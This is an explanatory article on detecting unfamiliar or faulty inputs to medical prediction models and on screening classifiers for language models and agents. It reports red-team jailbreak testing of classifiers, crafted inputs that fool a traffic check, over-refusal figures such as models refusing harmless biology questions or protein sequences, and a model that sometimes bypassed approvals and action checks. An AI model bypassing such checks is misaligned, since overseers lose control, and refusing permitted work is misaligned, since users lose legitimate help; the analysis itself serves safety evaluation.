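Recognising unfamiliar patients helps only if the model makes worse predictions for them. In a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) reports that predictions were worse for such patients both when comparing the quality of intensive-care units and when predicting falls. Azizmalayeri warns that unreliable predictions could distort judgements of a unit's quality and affect decisions about preventing falls. The abstract does not include how much worse the predictions were, and the full text is under embargo until July 2028.

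It is easy to see how such errors could distort a comparison of intensive-care units. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model* describes the usual measure, the standardised mortality ratio:

ratio = observed deaths / (average predicted risk × number of patients)

A ratio above 1 suggests that care may be worse than expected. Suppose a unit treats 900 familiar patients and 100 unfamiliar ones. The model correctly predicts a 10% risk of death for the familiar patients, but it predicts 15% for the unfamiliar ones, whose true risk is 30%. If care is as good as elsewhere, about 120 patients will die, while the model predicts 105. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths is then 1.14, which makes the unit's care look worse than it is.

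That alone would probably not get the unit labelled as an outlier. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, explain that a unit often counts as "in control" if its ratio is within limits that chance would exceed only 0.2% of the time. For the unit in the example, the upper limit would be about 1.3. They add that such wide limits can hide real increases in mortality. Narrower limits would reveal more of these increases, but prediction errors would then matter more.

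Leaving out the 100 unfamiliar patients would bring the ratio back to 1. But if poor care had caused the deaths among those patients, leaving them out would hide it.

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,693 people at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. The model predicted death within 30 days from age, kidney function and other information, and 3.3% of the patients died. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained the model on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth. They used an autoencoder to score how unfamiliar each patient was, and counted patients with scores above the 90th percentile as out-of-distribution.

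Predictions were much worse for the flagged patients at every hospital. At one hospital, the error rose gradually with unfamiliarity, then sharply among the most unfamiliar tenth of patients. A detector with a high threshold could therefore avoid many of the worst predictions there while withholding few predictions overall.

The measure of error may exaggerate the difference, however. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0. They chose it because a hospital's overall score is the weighted average of its subgroups' scores. But the Brier score rises when more patients die. If every patient in a group has a risk p and the model predicts exactly p, the expected score is p × (1 − p). That is 0.029 for a risk of 3% and 0.074 for a risk of 8%. If flagged patients are sicker,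 their score would be somewhat higher even if the model predicted their risk equally well, because it is less certain which of them will die.

The researchers recommend different responses depending on how many patients a hospital would flag. At two hospitals, the flagged group was fairly small, so staff could use the model and withhold its predictions for those patients. At the other three, a substantial share of patients would be flagged, and the researchers think the model should ideally be adapted.

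A trained autoencoder can also be sent to another hospital, which can use it to check its own patients without seeing anyone else's records. The researchers advise training the autoencoder on different patients from those used to train the prediction model.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Hospitals want to know whether a prediction is wrong, but a detector measures only how unfamiliar the input is. In Gutbrod and colleagues' surgery test, some unfamiliar images showed polyps in the bowel, and the classifier confidently labelled many of them "no instrument". That label is correct for images that show only a polyp, but the benchmark still counts it as a failure when a detector passes them.

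Familiar-looking patients can also get bad predictions. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues reweighted the heart-valve patients to resemble the training data, the gap in performance shrank or disappeared at three hospitals but remained larger at a fourth. They suggest that the model may have learned accidental patterns in its training data, or that the relationship between the inputs and the risk of death had changed. A detector that uses only the inputs can't detect a change in that relationship. For example, if a hospital's surgeons become more skilled, the model will overestimate the risk of death even though the patients and their blood results look the same as before.

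Flags can still be useful for deciding which cases to defer to a doctor. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and a detector flags 100 of them. If 25 of the flagged predictions and 90 of the other 900 are wrong, the detector is a poor test for errors, because it finds only 22% of them. But a doctor with time to review 100 cases would find 25 errors among the flagged ones and only 11 or 12 in a random selection. Doctors also have less reason to trust a prediction for an unfamiliar patient, even when nobody knows the error rate, because the model was tested on other kinds of patients.

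Deferral helps only if the doctor does better than the model on the deferred cases. The staff in Farrell's experiments did no better than the model, but they had only the same test results to work from. A doctor in intensive care can also examine the patient and may know about a treatment missing from the model's data.

### Small biases that look normal

A model can receive a wrong measurement even when the patient is of a familiar kind. Yesil, Talli and colleagues studied how much this matters in *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*. Their model used blood counts and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR), a measure of inflammation, to distinguish 107 patients on wards for acute inflammatory illness from 104 outpatients. The researchers then tested 26 combinations of bias in the white cell count, the platelet count and the ESR. All the biases met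 laboratory quality standards, at up to 7.7% for white cells, 6.7% for platelets and 31.6% for the ESR.

The AUC was 0.906 (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.99) with the original data and 0.878 with the worst combination. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a study of only 211 people could easily miss a real effect.

The AUC is also a poor measure of this kind of harm, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. The bias of 2 in the earlier HbA1c example would leave the order of patients and the AUC unchanged, even though it put many more people above the threshold for diabetes. Similarly, a bias could cause a sepsis model that alerts nurses at a fixed score to send many more or fewer alerts with almost no change in its AUC.

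An OOD detector would rarely notice such biases. Suppose the training patients have an average white cell count of 10 (standard deviation 4), an average platelet count of 250 (standard deviation 80) and an average ESR of 40 (standard deviation 30). The largest biases would move an average patient by 0.19, 0.21 and 0.42 standard deviations. If the tests are independent, that patient's squared Mahalanobis distance would be 0.19² + 0.21² + 0.42² ≈ 0.26. By comparison, 1% of ordinary patients exceed 11.3. Any threshold low enough to flag the biased results would also flag nearly all ordinary patients.

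Benchmarks can be misleading here. In one test, Azizmalayeri and colleagues simulated corrupted data by multiplying a measurement by 10, 100 or 1,000. A potassium of 4.2 would become at least 42, which a laboratory's limit check for absurd values would already have held. A detector's success on such data is weak evidence that it would detect a bias of 7%.

A running average would do better. With the invented figures above, it would need about 240 white cell counts to reveal the 7.7% bias.

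Small biases can also add up when a model combines several tests. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad cite a study of the MELD score, which estimates how ill a patient with liver disease is and helps decide who gets a transplant. An older version of the score is

3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

where the INR measures how slowly blood clots. If one laboratory's results for all three tests are 5% too high, its patients' scores rise by 24.55 × ln(1.05), or about 1.2 points. The ranking of patients within that hospital doesn't change, but they gain an unfair advantage over equally ill patients elsewhere.

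Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend analytical stress testing, in which developers add realistic bias, random error or missing values to the inputs and measure the model's performance again. For this test to be useful when a model has an alert threshold, developers should also count how many patients cross the threshold.

### Giving a model known test cases

Stress testing happens before a hospital relies on a model, but faults can also appear later. A hospital can check for them by giving the model known test cases, much as a laboratory runs control samples. Van Rossum and colleagues proposed such a method in 2026, called scenario-based multiparametric quality control, according to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site. They developed it for mSTOP, a model that predicts early in treatment which lung-cancer patients will not respond to immunotherapy.

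The test cases come from the studies that originally validated the model. An automated program compares the current input and output values with those expected for each test case, to check both the model and the computer systems that supply its data.

In an invented example, a hospital tests its prediction model with a stored case that has a creatinine of 106 µmol/L and an expected risk score of 0.62. One morning the model returns 0.71. The test program also compares the inputs and finds that creatinine reached the model as 1.2, because a software update had changed the unit to milligrams per decilitre. If the program had compared only the final scores, the hospital would have known that something was wrong, but not where.

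Test cases have an advantage over control samples, whose measured values always vary a little. Many prediction models always give the same output for the same input, so any difference beyond rounding is a real change. The cases must be varied, however, because a model built from decision trees may give the same score over a wide range of creatinine values, and a single case could then miss a unit error.

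The correct answers for the cases should not depend on the model either. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a system that influenced how people classified cases and was then retrained on data that included those classifications. This affected how well the updated model appeared to perform. They suggest testing later versions on independent data that people have reviewed.

Testing the model on known cases can't establish whether the next patient is unfamiliar. It also can't detect a biased analyser if the stored values enter the system after the measurement step. To check that step too, a laboratory could measure its control samples as usual and send the results to a test copy of the model. If the analyser read creatinine 5% too high, staff could then see both the measurement error and its effect on the risk score.

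## Screening what reaches a language model or agent

Companies that offer large language models also screen the inputs to those models. The best-documented screens detect harmful requests, such as a request for help making a chemical weapon. Developers build these screens by training classifiers on examples of harmful and harmless text. An out-of-distribution detector would be of little use because a dangerous request can closely resemble the training data.

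Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on the error rates and added computation of several versions of such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original version. An input classifier scored the user's request, and an output classifier scored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list for chemical weapons allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help in acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated example requests and answers from the list, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them, much as others trained models on artificial specimen mix-ups.

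In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts to get forbidden information, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

An error in the software around the classifiers also helped the human testers, who could receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error, because the flags were correct. The Mayo Clinic had a similar problem when its middleware did not act on the analyser's warning about haemolysis.

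### A cheap check before a costly one

The next version used a single classifier that scores each answer together with the request, since the same words can be harmless in reply to one question and harmful in reply to another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that this increased the computation needed for screening by 50%. They therefore put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it, and passed on only the exchanges that this first classifier flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits this arrangement, called a cascade, to a 2001 program for recognising objects in images, which used a quick first step to reject most of the candidates.

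In the final version, the first step is a linear probe. A language model computes many internal numbers, called activations, as it writes. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up, which costs almost nothing. One odd word can produce a high score by chance, so the program uses an exponentially weighted average of recent scores, as some laboratories do with patients' results. If the average exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from a small Claude model. The system then combines the two scores and refuses the request if the total is too high:

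final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A short calculation reproduces the saving in compute. Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange. In the earlier cascade, the smaller classifier used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5%, so the average is 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% in compute.

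Combining the scores also improves accuracy, because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers were more alike, so combining them helped less. A blood group is useful for confirming a mix-up for the same reason.

In a cascade, the second classifier never sees exchanges that the first step has passed, so it cannot catch the harmful ones that the first step missed. If the first step caught 98% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 97% of those, the system would catch only about 95%. In the earlier cascade, the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their test data. They could accept many false flags at that step because a false flag led only to another check.

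### How the final threshold was set

For most of the systems they compared, Cunningham and colleagues set the final threshold at the score where a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Some laboratories similarly set limits at percentiles of past results. If nearly all the WildChat conversations are harmless, this method fixes specificity at about 99.9% but does not fix sensitivity.

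The table compares the systems. A serious failure is an attack in which a paid tester obtained detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden test questions, usually eight.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, as rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
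| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% below the original 0.38%, as Anthropic reports, but only about a third below the 0.073% measured for the rebuilt version of the 2025 design. Two of the intermediate systems refused even less. The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than the last column suggests. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the 2025 design. At the 2025 design's failure rate, we would expect 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The testers' questions and payments also changed between rounds.

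The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. By the paper's definition, it is an upper limit on false holds, because some of the refused queries were presumably harmful. The figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it.

### One million requests a day

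Suppose a company receives one million requests a day, each from a different person, and wrongly holds 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will stop about 1,000 users a day. At 0.05% it will stop about 500, and at 0.38% about 3,800.

The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on what share of requests is harmful, which nobody knows. The table assumes that the screen catches 95% of harmful requests, which is probably optimistic because the figure comes from automated tests of the 2025 system.

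| Harmful requests | Number per day | PPV at 0.1% false holds | PPV at 0.05% false holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 8.7% | 16% |

If the screen catches 95% of harmful requests and flags only 0.05% of all traffic, at most about 1 request in 1,900 is harmful.

A PPV of 1% would be poor for a delta check, but it may be acceptable here because a false hold leaves someone without an answer, while missing a dangerous request could in the worst case help someone build a weapon that kills many people.

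People could not review every doubtful case. The probe would forward 55,000 exchanges a day, while the Sydney laboratory that tested Farrell's model investigated five samples a week. Reviewing only the 500 final refusals, at two minutes each, would take about 17 hours a day. A company could afford that, but few users would wait for a reply. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another classifier, suggests blocking requests automatically when confidence is high and sending less certain cases to a stronger classifier or a human queue.

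A company can also raise the PPV by using what it knows about the user. Anthropic says the safeguards on its Opus 5 and 5.5 models use "a range of account trust signals". At the lower false-hold rate in the table, the same flag has a PPV of 16% in a group where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and 0.2% in a group where 1 in a million is harmful. Applying stricter limits to the riskier group therefore makes sense, although honest newcomers will have more of their requests held.

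### A wider margin for more capable models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered much more than weapons. They flagged most requests about biology and chemistry, and they also screened for cybersecurity requests and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the user was told. A false hold does less harm under this arrangement because the user still gets an answer.

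Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate per session isn't directly comparable with a rate per request. If a session contained 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, five times the rate of the January system.

False holds are concentrated in a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards must have stopped roughly 40% of the questions. A biologist may see refusals all day, but an average over all users hides this because it includes people, such as historians, who may never see one.

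Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. It then rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier. In tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement doesn't report the classifier's sensitivity, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses more of that content.

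The number of flags can also fall because the rules have changed. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the reduction came from allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities, which the older safeguards had blocked. The announcement also describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, which is a different quantity because flags on those searches were correct under the old rules.

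The threshold depends on how much harm a missed request could do. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for that model because it was better at cyberattacks, and its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The Mayo Clinic followed the same principle when it relaxed its haemolysis limits for AST but kept them strict for troponin.

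### Deliberate and accidental anomalies

Unlike blood samples, inputs to a language model or agent may be deliberately designed to pass a screen. A classifier's sensitivity can therefore fall as soon as someone finds a kind of input it misses, whereas the error rates of a laboratory check stay roughly the same until the patients or instruments change.

*Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, a 2026 study, tested a statistical check meant to recognise network traffic from AI agents and give it priority. The check recognised 97.4% of the genuine traffic, but it also accepted 31 of 86 samples (36%) built to imitate it. The researchers therefore also capped the amount of priority traffic to limit the harm from fakes that got through.

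Anthropic faced a related choice about secrecy. At first, users could not see when Fable 5's safeguard against helping to develop advanced language models had acted. In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduces, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After complaints, Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and made the safeguard visible. It told Fortune (2026) that refining the classifiers might cause users to see more false positives. Making the safeguard visible was probably the right decision, since users who don't know about a hold can't report a mistaken one.

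### Waiting for better filters

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the pause was meant to ensure safety and security measures keep up with development. Three weeks earlier, the company had released Fable 5.2 to all users with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

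In August, Anthropic had defended the opposite choice, which was to release Fable 5 with a very broad filter. It said that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model's benefits by weeks or months. A pause blocks every request to the new model, including harmless ones. The change suggests that Anthropic no longer expects a wider margin to be enough for its next models, or thinks that a wide enough margin would block too much useful work.

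### When an agent reads documents and tool outputs

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a database and reading the results. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on Fable models check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the user switches back to Fable while the flagged request is still in the conversation, the classifiers may flag it again.

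Longer tasks are also more likely to trigger a false hold, just as larger panels of laboratory tests are. If an agent takes 500 steps and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false hold, 39% of tasks will be interrupted at least once, or 22% if the chance is 0.05%. Because flags cluster by subject, the real share is probably lower overall and much higher for some kinds of work.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for agents, the safeguards diverted Fable 5's responses to Opus 4.8 in roughly 15% of tasks. This estimate is based on the pass rates reported in the article on benchmark problems: 22.8% for tasks Fable handled itself, 17.6% for diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable a score of zero whenever the safeguards intervened.

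These classifiers screen for forbidden subjects, so they would pass an invoice with the wrong total. Laboratory checks are designed to detect wrong data, which is a separate problem for an agent that acts on what it reads. There seem to be no published error rates for range checks, delta checks or running averages on an agent's tool outputs, so the case for using them has to rely on reasoning from other fields.

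Format and range checks should carry over well to structured fields, such as dates, prices and quantities. If an agent orders supplies for a hospital, a program can hold a delivery date of 31 February, a negative price or an order for 40,000 beds before the agent acts on it. It can also check whether the lines of an invoice add up to the total. A mismatch is strong evidence of an error, as is an albumin result higher than total protein. But a price of £52 that should have been £25 will pass a range check, as will a wrong but plausible potassium result. Range checks don't apply to free text, such as a paragraph of a contract.

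An ordinary program should apply these rules, because a language model may get the format wrong. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected a harmless protein sequence because it contained the letters B and Z, which the model mistook for invalid codes. Both are standard symbols for an uncertain amino acid, and a program with the full list of symbols would have accepted them. The model rejected no other sequence, so it passed every toxin in the test. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxins, but also 37.6% of the harmless sequences. If 1 sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, only about 0.2% of its refusals would involve a toxin.

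A delta check needs an earlier value of the same quantity, and that quantity has to be stable. Suppose an agent handles insurance claims and the database returns the wrong customer's record. A date of birth never changes and differs between most people, so comparing it with the date already on file would reveal nearly every such mix-up. Account balances and search results are poor choices because they can legitimately change from one hour to the next. A delta check can't screen a document that the agent is reading for the first time, because it has no earlier value to compare.

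Even a good delta check will mostly flag real changes. Suppose a company pays 1,000 suppliers, and in one year 20 of them change bank accounts and the account number for one other is wrong. A rule that holds a payment whenever the number changes will flag all 21, so its PPV is about 5%. That is acceptable if reviewing a payment means phoning the supplier on a number already on file. Asking the agent to reread the same document would be no better than retesting a mislabelled tube, which would not reveal the wrong label.

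Monitoring averages requires a steady stream of similar items. A company whose agents process thousands of invoices a day could track the average amount or the share with a missing field. A personal assistant that reads a lease in the morning and debugs a program in the afternoon handles inputs too different from one another to average.

The share of requests that a classifier flags can also serve as the average. Suppose this share is normally 0.05% and doubles to 0.1%. With limits at three standard deviations, the expected increase reaches the limit after about 18,000 requests, which would contain 18 flags instead of the usual 9. A service with a million requests a day would receive that many requests in 26 minutes, while one with 1,000 a day would need 18 days.

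As with patients' results, the chart can't show why the rate has changed. The cause could be an attack, a news story that prompts people to ask about a virus, or a new version of the classifier. Anthropic's August update would have caused a sharp fall in biology flags even if users' requests had stayed the same. Staff would have to set new limits after each such update, and run a fixed set of known requests through the old and new versions to see what had changed.

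A hold must also be one the agent cannot bypass. A laboratory's software can keep a result from the doctor, but an agent whose tool output has been held may look for the same information elsewhere. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, could still sometimes bypass approvals and the automatic checks on its actions.
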